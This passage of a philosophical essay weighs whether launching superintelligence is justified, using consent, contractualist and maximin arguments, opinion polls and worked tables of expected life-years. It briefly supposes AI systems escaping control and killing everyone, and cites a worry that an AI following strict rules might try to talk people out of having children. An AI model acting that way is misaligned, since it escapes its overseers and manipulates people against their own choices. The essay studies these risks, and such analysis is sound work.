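People put up with many risks because they can leave, somebody will compensate them if things go wrong, or they can vote against whoever is responsible. Someone who dislikes living near a chemical plant can sometimes move, but nobody can move away from a system that threatens the whole planet, and people born after a lock-in would have no earlier arrangement to go back to.

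Compensation often makes useful but risky activities acceptable. The philosopher Richard Endörfer sees it as an important part of the compromise between banning them, which would mean giving up a great deal, and letting the victims bear the harm. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. An alternative is to pay people in advance for being put at risk. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory* discusses a hospital visitor called Jones, whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation that slightly raises her risk of a lethal cancer. If a court waits to see whether she falls ill and she dies, no sum is likely to make up for her death. It could instead compensate her at once for the risk. Governments could similarly compensate people alive today, perhaps by giving everyone a share in AI companies before a launch. But they could not pay people who will be born in 2100 until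 long after the risk had been taken.

Madeleine Hayenhjelm proposes in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that the risks people may impose should be limited by whether the harm could be repaired. On one version of the principle, it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that no one could realistically repair, which would rule out risking extinction or permanent lock-in. An advantage of the principle is that people can apply it without knowing the probability of disaster, but taken literally, it would forbid imposing even a minute chance of irreparable harm.

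Finally, unlike living people, future people cannot object now. Institutions could speak for them, but someone alive would have to choose the spokespeople and guess what they should say.

Past generations took risks without consulting us either, and we are mostly glad they did. Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power and cars. Those inventions left later people able to regulate them, replace them or repair some of the damage. One might defend such risks as part of a fair system in which each generation inherits the benefits of its ancestors' risks and takes some of its own. But a gamble that might leave no later people, or leave them permanently powerless, could end the system that is supposed to justify it.

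### Vetoes, car journeys and children

In medicine, a patient who refuses treatment is entitled to be left alone. Häggström grants that we cannot simply extend this right to engineering projects that affect millions. Hansson pointed out in 2006 that giving every affected person a veto would in effect forbid such projects. If everyone had always had a veto, there would have been hardly any technological progress. But without one, individuals cannot opt out, so he thinks we should not call the result informed consent. Pak-Hang Wong has discussed the problem for geoengineering, which Häggström considers perhaps the closest parallel to AI in the literature.

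A veto would also let one healthy person block a treatment that every patient in a hospital wanted, which in most cases would be outrageous. Patients are entitled to take very large risks with their own lives. If developers could test superintelligence on volunteers alone, there would be little to object to, but nobody knows how to do that. Even so, the hospital case shows that unanimous consent is too much to require as a general rule. Häggström asks for democratic consent instead. A veto limited to gambles that might kill everyone would not have stopped the printing press, but it would hold up superintelligence for as long as a single person refused.

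A second objection is that everyday life also puts others at risk of death, so imposing such a risk cannot always be wrong. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), the blogger Nicholas Decker notes that we might run someone over on the way to work, pass on the flu in conversation, or even catch a disease outdoors that goes on to wipe out humanity. He says that once we start arguing about which probabilities are too high, we have accepted consequentialism, the view that only results matter.

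He is right about the first point but not the second. A person can believe in rights and still think that a one in six chance of shooting somebody violates them while a one in a billion chance does not. William D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, quotes Mitchell Barrington's account of a good theory of this kind, which would forbid acts with a high enough chance of violating a duty, whatever the benefits, but let good results justify small enough risks. No such theory is generally accepted yet. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, says that no one has proposed a credible way to derive the probability limit, and that it seems implausible to set one without regard to the benefits. This gap matters most for risks near the limit, and the risk from AI is far above it if Häggström and Amodei are even roughly right about the danger.

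Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill take the point about everyday life further. A drive to the shops slightly alters when other people conceive children, and so who is born, and some of those people will suffer badly. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it or failing to do good, we should apparently do as little as possible. D'Alessandro accepts Charlotte Unruh's reply that when an act raises nobody's risk of harm beforehand, causing a harm is no worse than allowing one. This reply excuses the drive's effects on unknown descendants, but it less easily excuses launching a system that might kill people already alive, although Bostrom could answer that a launch also lowers their risk of dying of old age.

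Parents raise the hardest problem, because they too expose someone to serious harm without consent. Everyone who is born will suffer pain and eventually die. In 1999 Seana Shiffrin compared having a child to the act of a rich man who wants to help islanders he cannot contact, and drops gold on them from a plane. Most are delighted, but one block breaks a man's arm. The injured man ends up much richer, yet he has a complaint, because the donor injured him merely to give him a benefit. A rescuer who breaks an unconscious man's arm while pulling him out of a burning car has a better excuse, since she is saving him from something worse. Having a child is closer to dropping gold, because a person who does not yet exist does not need to be saved from anything.

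Shiffrin did not conclude that having children is always wrong, but D'Alessandro shows how a strict rule leads to that conclusion. If it is impermissible to impose serious harm on people without their consent, having a child breaks the rule, while staying childless wrongs nobody. Similarly, if harms count for much more than benefits, having a child is wrong unless the good in a typical life dramatically outweighs the bad. If everyone followed these rules, humanity would die out. D'Alessandro worries that an AI system built to obey them might try to talk us out of reproducing, or do something worse. Such rules are also a problem for opponents of the AI gamble, because the rule they use to reject a risk of extinction would, if applied strictly, require extinction.

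I think opponents of imposing risk without consent have to give up the strict rule against it, since that rule would also forbid having children. They can keep a narrower rule that protects people now alive. A failed launch of advanced AI would kill people who are already alive, whereas a child has no earlier life for its parents to put at risk. Parents can also look after the child and try to put right what goes wrong. It is less clear whether the narrower rule protects people who will exist only if the launch goes ahead, since that depends on whether anyone can wrong them at all.

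Shiffrin's distinction also helps to assess the comparisons that Bostrom and Häggström use. Bostrom's surgeon is saving a patient from something worse, while Häggström's driver offers only a small benefit. A cure for ageing would be a rescue, so Bostrom's comparison is the better one for people who are dying. But the rescuer at the burning car may break the arm of the man she is saving, not that of a passer-by. She may also act without permission only because he is unconscious, whereas most of the eight billion people whom AI developers might endanger could answer if asked.

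### Asking the living

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, launched the statement on 22 October 2025. It has gathered more than 71,000 signatures. Its supporters include Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

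The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says in the institute's press release that the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Russell leaves out the demand for public buy-in. Even if every scientist thought a system safe, its makers would still have to wait for the public to agree. The statement does not specify which public or how large a majority would be enough.

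The same press release quotes Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, as saying that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether it was acceptable, and that the institute had. The institute's survey covered only 2,000 adults in the United States. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but some of the 95% may have had no opinion.

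A campaigner's poll deserves some suspicion, but pollsters with less at stake found much the same a year later:

- The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Independent safety standards had the support of 86%, even if they delayed development.
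- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey of 2,140 adults that month by AP-NORC, a polling centre. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.
- Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported at the end of October that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

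These results make it very hard to claim that the American public has agreed to a race. They are weaker evidence about whether people would accept a particular gamble. Decker believes that everyone alive would take some risk of death in exchange for immortality. These figures don't settle whether he is right, because a person can think AI is moving too fast and still want to take the gamble in ten years. The figures also cover only one country, with about 4% of the world's population.

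Voters leave most technical questions to people they trust, but in Quinnipiac's poll 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in AP-NORC's poll 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in August 2025 he thought nothing like that existed. By the 2026 American midterms, the subject had at least become an issue that might sway votes.

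Even an informed majority would not have the authority of a consenting patient. If six of the ten people in a lifeboat vote that all ten must play Russian roulette, the other four have not consented. Democracies impose risks on people who voted against them, and we usually accept this because the losing side can campaign to reverse the decision. It could not reverse extinction or a permanent dictatorship, which is a reason to require much more than a bare majority, and agreement well beyond the country where the companies are based.

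A majority can also do harm by refusing a new technology. Aaronson believes that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were protecting the future, and that by driving up its cost they left the world more dependent on fossil fuels. Their descendants will live with the warmer climate. If he is right, public opposition doesn't guarantee that waiting is better for later generations. But when the public is opposed, developers can't excuse themselves by saying that people agreed to the risk.

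### Guessing for the unborn

Future people cannot vote, but one might ask what they would agree to. Decker considers offering the gamble of developing advanced AI to everyone who would be born in a world without it. He says they would refuse, but he does not think the offer makes much sense. Delaying a conception by even a moment results in a different person, so there is no fixed group to consult. We would have to ask everyone who could ever exist, which he thinks would amount to utilitarianism. He concludes that we should go by the preferences of people alive now.

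We can predict some of what future people would object to without knowing who they will be. An electrician knows that whoever lives in a house in fifty years would object to wiring that might electrocute them. Similarly, people born in the next century would very probably object to permanent servitude, even if the gamble that led to it had given their great-grandparents a good chance of a cure for cancer. This argument does not extend to extinction, which would leave nobody to object.

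Still, a guess about what people would accept is not their consent. Doctors who operate on an unconscious patient can ask the family what the patient values, and the patient can usually complain afterwards. Nobody knows future people well enough to say what they will value, and the gamble would help shape those values. The rulers of a locked-in society could raise every child to be grateful for it, and that gratitude would not show that anyone had the right to take the risk.

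## Contractualism: weighing one person's complaint against another's

Although developers cannot get consent from people who have not been born, they can consider how they would justify a launch to each person it might harm. Contractualists think that right and wrong depend on this kind of justification. In the best-known version of the view, from T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by someone.

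The word "reasonably" makes this test less demanding than requiring everyone's consent. A healthy person who vetoes a treatment that every hospital patient wants has no reasonable objection, because the treatment would place no burden on him.

### What makes an objection reasonable

In *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation, a bednet charity), the research group Rethink Priorities retells one of Scanlon's examples. Jones, a technician, is stuck against live wires in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final and is getting painful shocks. You can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for ten minutes, which would annoy millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks you must free him. Jones can reasonably reject a principle that would leave him there, because the shocks are far worse for him than missing ten minutes is for any one viewer.

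Scanlon reaches this result by allowing people to object only for personal reasons, which concern what a principle would do to them. Nobody may complain that a policy lowers the total amount of well-being in the world, so Bostrom's sum over galaxies doesn't count as an objection. People also may not pool their complaints, so we have to compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's in turn, and his is always stronger.

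Defenders of this ban on aggregation point out that nobody suffers the sum of a million small annoyances. Frances Kamm adds that even weighing trivial harms against a terrible one disrespects the person facing it. Numbers can still break ties. If you could save either one person or two others from death, Scanlon thinks you should save the two, because otherwise you would be acting as if the second person in the pair were not there.

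Many philosophers find a complete ban on adding up complaints too strict. Alex Voorhoeve and other defenders of partial aggregation would let complaints add up when they are close enough in strength. They would save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death, but they would not let one person die to spare any number of people a headache.

### Complaints about risks

The more a person stands to lose, the stronger their complaint. This principle is easy to apply to Jones, but harder to apply when nobody knows who will lose. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by the harms people will suffer, whoever they turn out to be.

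In the 2025 chapter *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran shows how far apart the ex ante and ex post readings can be. In the example, exactly one person in a group of a million will die of a disease, and nobody can tell who. A pill would prevent the death but make everyone temporarily nauseous, which is worse for each person than a one-in-a-million risk of dying. Ex ante, everyone has reason to refuse the pill, but ex post, one person has a complaint of certain death against withholding it, which easily outweighs any complaint about nausea.

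In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) defends the ex ante reading with a case adapted from Johann Frick. A million children will die unless they all get the same vaccine. One vaccine is 99% effective, so 10,000 children will still die, but nobody knows which ones. The other protects everyone except 10,000 children with a known gene, whom it kills. The two programmes look the same ex post, but ex ante the children with the gene have an overwhelming complaint against the second, and choosing the first seems clearly right.

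Taken strictly, the ex ante reading has its own ugly implication, that we should sacrifice any number of unidentified people to save one person we can identify. Frick therefore treats the strongest individual complaint as only part of what makes an act right.

### When everyone shares the same risk

In Curran's main case, Chancy Treatment, 100 million people each face a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would remove that risk. Arthur already has the disease and will almost certainly die without an expensive treatment, which is 99.999% likely to cure him. There is enough money for the pills or for Arthur's treatment, but not both.

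The pill would save 5,000 people on average. Ex ante, Arthur still has the strongest complaint, because his near-certain death outweighs anyone else's one-in-20,000 risk. Ex post, the result depends on whether the risks are independent. If they are, about 5,000 people will almost certainly die without the pill, and their complaints are as strong as Arthur's. Scanlon would then decide by the number of people on each side.

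Now suppose that the risks are linked, so that either nobody catches the disease or all 100 million do. The average is still 5,000 deaths, but no possible outcome has exactly 5,000 deaths. Curran therefore counts 100 million complaints of death and discounts each one by 99.995%, because the pill changes the chance of each death by only 0.005 percentage points. Arthur now wins on both readings. Curran thinks that many of the catastrophes that worry longtermists, who give priority to improving the very long-term future, have this all-or-nothing structure, including asteroid strikes and AI going rogue.

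*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) applies the argument to AI. A philanthropist can save ten dying patients or pay for AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country, so it would save 50 lives on average. Curran holds that the philanthropist must save the patients. The philanthropist could not tell them that he was letting them die to save 50 others, because he is almost certain that nobody else would die if he saved them.

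Partial aggregation does not help the research either, in Curran's view. Building on Voorhoeve's work, she tests whether a smaller complaint counts against a larger one by asking whether you would be allowed to refuse to bear the smaller harm yourself to spare someone the larger. If Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road with poor visibility, he isn't allowed to refuse to cross because of a tiny risk that a car will kill him. By the same test, tiny risks of death don't count against the complaints of people facing near-certain death, and we may not add them up.

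Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to Curran that one could compare the harms before discounting them. The philanthropist would then weigh deaths against deaths, which are comparable, and discount and add them afterwards. Curran replies that this would make ordinary life impossible. Airlines could never save passengers time by flying over an island with one inhabitant, however small the risk of a plane falling on him, because no amount of saved time compares with a death.

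Curran concludes that people in the far future usually have very weak claims to our help. She sets aside the non-identity problem and assumes that future people can complain just as living people can. Their claims are weak because we can rarely do much to change their prospects. There are exceptions, such as leaving them money in a trust. Speeding up progress may also help them fairly reliably, but Curran thinks that bringing it forward by, say, five years would make only a slight difference to each of them. This counts against rushing advanced AI for the sake of distant generations.

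In *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* (Intergenerational Justice Review, *Existential and unknown risks for future generations*, 2022), Moreno reaches a similar conclusion from John Taurek's stricter view that numbers never count. Moreno argues that we have to consider how likely we are to help, even though that view might seem to favour the future because the worst-off person who will ever live has probably not been born yet. Suppose we could reduce the chance that a ship carrying 1,000 people sinks by one in a thousand, or give 1,000 patients a drug that independently reduces each one's chance of dying by the same amount. Either would save one life on average, but the drug has a 63% chance of saving at least one person, while the work on the ship has a 0.1% chance of saving anyone. Moreno thinks AI alignment is like the ship, and recommends concentrating on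 the near and medium term, except for extinction risks that we have a good enough chance of reducing.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, argue that moral limits of this kind give way when the stakes are high enough, just as we should lie to save ten lives. Heikkinen replies that each of those ten people has a much stronger claim than the person who hears the lie. That differs from letting one person die to prevent every broken fingernail in the history of the universe, where the total may be huge but each person's claim is trivial. This is a good answer when the total consists of trivial harms, but it is less convincing for extinction, which would kill every living person.

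### Donald and the volcano

Curran's conclusion would apply to much more than AI. In a case she calls Natural Disaster, a city of ten million people lies below a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. A government can either protect the city with an engineering project or pay for treatment that will save one dying patient, Donald. The project would save 5,000 lives on average. But the residents' risks are linked, since either all of them would die or none would, so by Curran's reasoning the government must save Donald and leave the city unprotected. Almost everyone would think that absurd, and Curran agrees that it would be hard to accept.

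Curran's first reply is that governments can justify a whole programme of disaster protection even if they cannot justify each project. Any one flood barrier may never be needed, but a country that builds enough of them can expect to save somebody. For projects like the one in Natural Disaster, the programme would have to be very large. If each project has an independent 0.05% chance of saving a city, a government would need about 2,400 projects for a 70% chance of saving at least one city. The same chance would require about 2.4 million projects like the philanthropist's AI research, so the reply does separate the two cases, as Curran intends.

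She admits it has other weaknesses. A 70% chance of saving lives still falls short of Donald's near-certain rescue, so justifying the programme would require partial aggregation. A useless project could also pass the test simply by being part of a successful programme.

Curran's second reply is better. We know how to protect people from many natural disasters, for example with earthquake-resistant buildings and evacuation plans. These measures are unlikely to save anyone in a given year only because earthquakes and eruptions are rare, and the chance that they save someone grows as we look further ahead. Efforts to help people in the far future are uncertain mainly because we do not know whether they will work at all, and looking further ahead does not make us more confident that they will.

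This still leaves a city unprotected if its only danger is one unlikely eruption in the near future. Curran does not claim to have removed the difficulty. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can justify both saving people like Jones and dealing with catastrophic risks.

### Launching is different from failing to help

Curran's cases are about whom to help. The philanthropist did not create the AI risk, so if he treats the patients instead of funding the research, he only leaves an existing danger in place. A company that launches a dangerous system creates the danger. People who would die in a failed launch could complain that the company killed them, which is usually a much more serious complaint than that it failed to save them. Curran's argument misses this difference because she measures complaints only by their effect on well-being. Contractualists can account for it, because a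 principle that lets others kill you is easier to reject than one that lets them spend their money elsewhere. Those who believe in a right against being put at risk have another reason to distinguish creating a danger from failing to remove one.

The probabilities are also very different. The philanthropist's donation lowers each person's risk by five in ten million. Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and ten years of safety research would cut this to 5%. Waiting would then lower each person's risk from the launch by 15 percentage points, which is 300,000 times as much. When objectors pointed out that some catastrophes are quite likely, Curran answered that what matters is how much we can reduce a risk, and that we can seldom reduce long-term risks by much. If waiting works this well, her answer supports waiting.

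In a post for Rethink Priorities, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author argue that contractualist donors should generally prefer malaria nets to work on extinction risks. They concede that AI could be an exception if it is dangerous enough to people now alive and donors can reduce that danger enough. They doubt that most people should think AI meets these conditions, partly because people commonly assume that such work lowers the risk of extinction by only about one in 10,000. That estimate may be fair for a donor, but it is of little use in assessing a company's decision whether to launch an AI system, since the company controls the launch itself.

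Anyone who might be born in 2100 has only a minute ex ante complaint against launching advanced AI, however dangerous the launch. Rethink Priorities notes that a man produces about two trillion sperm in his life, so even with the parents fixed, any particular possible child is almost certain never to exist. The ex post reading lets us consider whoever would be born into a locked-in dictatorship. If waiting made that outcome 15 percentage points less likely, their complaint would keep 15% of its strength. In Curran's linked cases, future people have almost no complaint on either reading, but when the risk is large enough, the choice of reading greatly affects how strong their complaint is.

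### Ada and Ben

People alive now have substantial complaints whether we launch superintelligence now or wait. Suppose Ada is 85 and has an 80% chance of dying within ten years, while Ben is 10 and has a 1% chance. Without superintelligence, Ada could expect to live another 6 years and Ben another 65. As before, launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and waiting ten years cuts that risk to 5%.

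If a successful launch would add 20 years to a person's life, launching now gives Ada an 80% chance of 26 more years, or about 21 on average. If the developers wait, she can still expect about 6 years, plus a 19% chance of being alive for a successful launch and gaining 20 more, for an average of about 10. Ben is almost certain to be alive in ten years, so he does better if they wait for the safer launch. The table gives the expected years each has left.

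| | Launch now | Wait ten years | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, if success adds 20 years | 21 | 10 | Loses 11 by waiting |
| Ben, if success adds 20 years | 68 | 81 | Loses 13 by launching now |
| Ada, if success adds 1,400 years | 1,125 | 272 | Loses 853 by waiting |
| Ben, if success adds 1,400 years | 1,172 | 1,379 | Loses 207 by launching now |

With modest medical progress, Ben has the slightly stronger complaint, and the developers should wait. If success instead adds 1,400 years, close to what Bostrom assumes, Ada loses about 850 years and Ben a little over 205, so the developers should launch. The two complaints are equal when success adds about 24 years. If contractualists compared only Ada and Ben, a forecast about medicine would therefore determine whether the developers should launch.

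Cara is also 10, but she has a disease that gives her an 80% chance of dying within the decade, and a successful launch would cure her. Even if success adds only 20 years to a normal lifespan, she loses about 48 expected years if the developers wait, far more than Ben loses if they launch now. Under a strict ban on adding up different people's complaints, Cara's complaint decides the matter, so the developers should launch even if there are billions of people like Ben.

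The ex post reading also favours launching if complaints can't be added. At today's death rate, roughly 620 million people, many of them children, would almost certainly die during a ten-year wait. Launching now would have an 80% chance of saving them, if the cures came quickly enough. The people an early launch might kill all share one risk, which waiting would lower by 15 percentage points. Curran's method therefore discounts their complaints to 15% of full strength, but discounts the complaints of those who would die waiting only to 80%. Linked risks, which weakened the claims of future people in her cases, here weaken living people's complaints against a gamble that might kill them all. That is hard to accept, since most people would think it worse, if anything, for everyone to share the same fate.

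Partial aggregation leads to the opposite result. Harry had to run a tiny risk to save a choking child, but nobody has to accept an extra 15% risk of death to rescue a stranger. By Curran's own test, the complaints of people like Ben are therefore relevant to Cara's and can add up. Ex post, about 7.4 billion people who would otherwise survive the decade have complaints at 15% strength, equivalent to 1.1 billion deaths. Those who would die during the wait have complaints at 80% strength, equivalent to half a billion deaths, so on these numbers the developers should wait.

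Adding up the ex ante complaints also favours waiting. Even if success adds 1,400 years, only people with more than about a 16% chance of dying within the decade are better off with an immediate launch, and most people in rich countries do not face a risk that high until at least their sixties. But once nearly everyone's complaint counts, adding up complaints amounts to adding up the expected years of everyone alive, the kind of sum contractualists wanted to avoid.

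Those who reject all aggregation could still side with Ben if they think it is worse for developers to kill him than to leave Cara to die of her disease. On the ex ante figures, they would have to count each year he loses from the risk of the launch as about four of the years she loses by waiting. That ratio is not extreme, since many people believe killing someone is much worse than failing to save them.

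## Maximin: giving priority to the worst outcome

The comparison of Ada and Ben relied on estimates of how likely extinction is. Someone who distrusts such estimates could instead use maximin, which is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying it only requires ranking the outcomes from best to worst.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates maximin with a choice between two options. The first yields 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and the second yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is one point better, even though this gives up a chance of 15. That choice would be absurd if we knew that the 15 was 99% likely.

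The economist John Harsanyi thought the rule was absurd in ordinary life too. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is dull and badly paid, but close to home. The other is excellent, but it is in Chicago and starts the next day, so she would have to fly there. Since the plane might crash, under maximin she must take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants the other one. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi says, she could never cross a street or get married.

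### Rawls's conditions

John Rawls, whose theory Harsanyi was attacking, agreed that maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described three special conditions under which it makes sense: the person choosing cannot reliably estimate the probabilities, she cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the options she would reject could have outcomes she could hardly accept. The case for maximin is strongest when all three hold fully. At least two do not hold in Harsanyi's flight example, because we know roughly how often planes crash and the better job matters a lot to the person choosing.

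In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's three conditions into a principle for public policy, the Core Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, governments should avoid the worst case when the three conditions hold and the outcomes considered are realistic. Without the requirement of realism, a regulator would have to guard against every imaginable disaster.

Gardiner imagines a choice between two options. The first leads to either winning $100 or getting shot, and the second to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. He thinks climate change is similar, because the damage could be catastrophic and stabilising emissions would be affordable.

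*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule can capture what it means to be careful. It describes several precautions that people take in navigation and finds no scale for ranking them from weak to strong. AI companies also take varied precautions, and people can see the point of a measure like Anthropic's 14-day wait without a theory about worst cases.

### Testing the conditions on superintelligence

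The legal scholar Matthew Tokson thinks AI is a prime case for maximin. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equivalent. Tokson treats this estimate as a best guess under great uncertainty and argues that governments should regulate now instead of waiting for exact figures.

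Tokson also answers critics who say nobody can estimate the risk. He says we can separately estimate how likely developers are to build superhuman AI, how likely it is to have goals that conflict with ours, and how likely it would then be to wipe us out, and multiply the three. As evidence, he cites machines that already beat people at chess, AI systems that have misbehaved, and species that humans have driven extinct. But if this reply works, he has less need for maximin, because even rough probabilities would let a government weigh the gains against the losses.

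In practice the estimates are very uncertain. If each of Tokson's three probabilities could lie anywhere between 20% and 80%, the product could be anything from 0.8% to 51%. This range is better than total ignorance, but it may be close enough to ignorance to satisfy Rawls's condition about probabilities. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when people can imagine the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* holds that this does happen and that AI may be an example, though many economists deny that it ever happens.

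People can also have reason to focus on the worst case when they know the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from the view that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. For example, a father may know exactly how rare accidents are and still not let his daughter play near a railway line.

Rawls's condition that people care very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum is the hardest to meet. In Bostrom's model, people stand to live 1,400 more years instead of 40, and most of us care about that difference. Gardiner could say that the world can afford to deal with climate change, but nobody can tell a dying woman that she would lose little by giving up a cure. The guaranteed minimum also has to be acceptable, and for Ada, who is 85, it is about six more years.

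According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition differently, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. The size of the gain Bostrom promises would then be irrelevant. But people risk their own lives for fairly small gains, as the New Yorker does if she flies to Chicago, so a person's own death is not usually such an outcome. If extinction is one, the reason must be something beyond each person's death, such as losing everyone they love or the end of human history.

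If the choice is between launching superintelligence now and launching it in ten years, the condition is easier to meet for young people than for Ada, because they can expect the same cures either way, so anyone who applies Gardiner's principle to AI has to decide whose gains count.

Extinction and permanent dictatorship are intolerable, but maximin helps only if some other option carries no risk of an equally bad outcome. Bostrom denies that any option meets this condition. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe from other technologies to grow, and thinks superintelligence could help us avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. If a runaway AI is realistic enough to count under maximin, an engineered pandemic is too.

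*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) asks whether general intelligence helps a species survive. It argues that alignment research assumes human-level AI is desirable, when developers should first have to justify building it. This is a fair demand, but if intelligence tends to destroy the species that has it, humans are in danger with or without AI.

The best-known precautionary principle in international law is much weaker than maximin. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the legal precautionary principle to AI and finds that the threat of extinction could, in theory, require regulation even while scientists disagree about the threat. A government could accept this conclusion without giving the worst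 case absolute priority.

### When every option can end in extinction

Suppose developers can launch superintelligence now, in ten years, or never. Suppose also, for simplicity, that ten years of research would make an unsafe system safe. In the last column of the table, an engineered pandemic will kill everyone within ten years unless superintelligence prevents it.

| | AI is safe now | AI is unsafe now | AI is safe now, and a pandemic is coming |
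|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | Good future, soon | Extinction | Good future, soon |
| Wait ten years | Good future, later | Good future, later | Extinction |
| Never launch | Life much as today | Life much as today | Extinction |

Without the pandemic column, maximin recommends waiting, because the worst outcome of waiting is that the good future comes late. (If the research might fail, waiting could also end in extinction, and maximin would recommend never launching.) With the pandemic column, every option can end in extinction, so the worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin doesn't favor any option.

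Maximin gives no answer even if the chance of the pandemic is one in a billion. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic would exclude such a remote threat, but then someone has to decide how likely a threat must be to count. That decision requires rough probabilities, and the main attraction of maximin was that it didn't need them.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe discarding dominated options as the first step in any decision under uncertainty. One option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. In the table, waiting dominates never launching, because it leads to a better future in the first two columns and the same disaster in the third. This assumes that research will succeed. Neither of the remaining options dominates the other, and Dominitz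 and Manski hold that no single way of choosing between such options is best.

Leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. Here it recommends launching now, because a good future soon is better than a good future later. That is surprising for such a cautious rule, and it depends on how we divide the possibilities into columns. We could split "AI is unsafe now" into one state in which the system escapes control and another in which a terrorist uses it to kill everyone. Launching now would then lead to extinction in two columns and waiting in only one, so leximin would recommend waiting, even though the danger is the same.

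Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result any option would have produced in the same state of the world, so the rule requires numbers for how good each outcome is. Using Bostrom's figures, we can assign 0 years of life to extinction, 40 to life continuing much as it is today and 1,400 to a successful launch now. A successful launch after ten years is worth about 1,100 on average, because in his model more than a fifth of people would die before it.

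| | AI is safe now | AI is unsafe now | AI is safe now, and a pandemic is coming | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0 | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Wait ten years | 300 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Never launch | 1,360 | 1,060 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

On these numbers, the developers should launch now. If we remove the pandemic column, the largest regret from waiting falls to 300 years and they should wait, so the recommendation again depends on a single column.

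*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) offers a way to soften this. It gives each state a weight for how fully it belongs among the possibilities, and multiplies the regrets in that state by it. If AI's being safe and its being unsafe each have a weight of 1, waiting is best whenever the pandemic's weight is below about 0.79. This is more sensible than counting a far-fetched threat fully or not at all, though the weights function much like probabilities.

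The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the probabilities but gives worse outcomes more weight. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) compares two policies. An "industrious" policy has a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to future people, and is otherwise worth 500. A precautionary policy cuts the chance of disaster to 1%, but is otherwise worth 0. The industrious policy has the higher expected value, at −25 compared with −100. A cautious person might replace the probability *p* of the better outcome with the smaller number p²·⁵. The industrious policy is then worth about −760 and the precautionary one about −250, so this person would prefer the precautionary policy.

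With this weighting, the worse half of the possibilities matters nearly five times as much as the better half. Buchak thinks that a reasonable person could hardly be more cautious, and that maximin goes too far because it ignores good outcomes altogether. We can apply the same weighting to Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching:

(1 − x)²·⁵ × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 76%.

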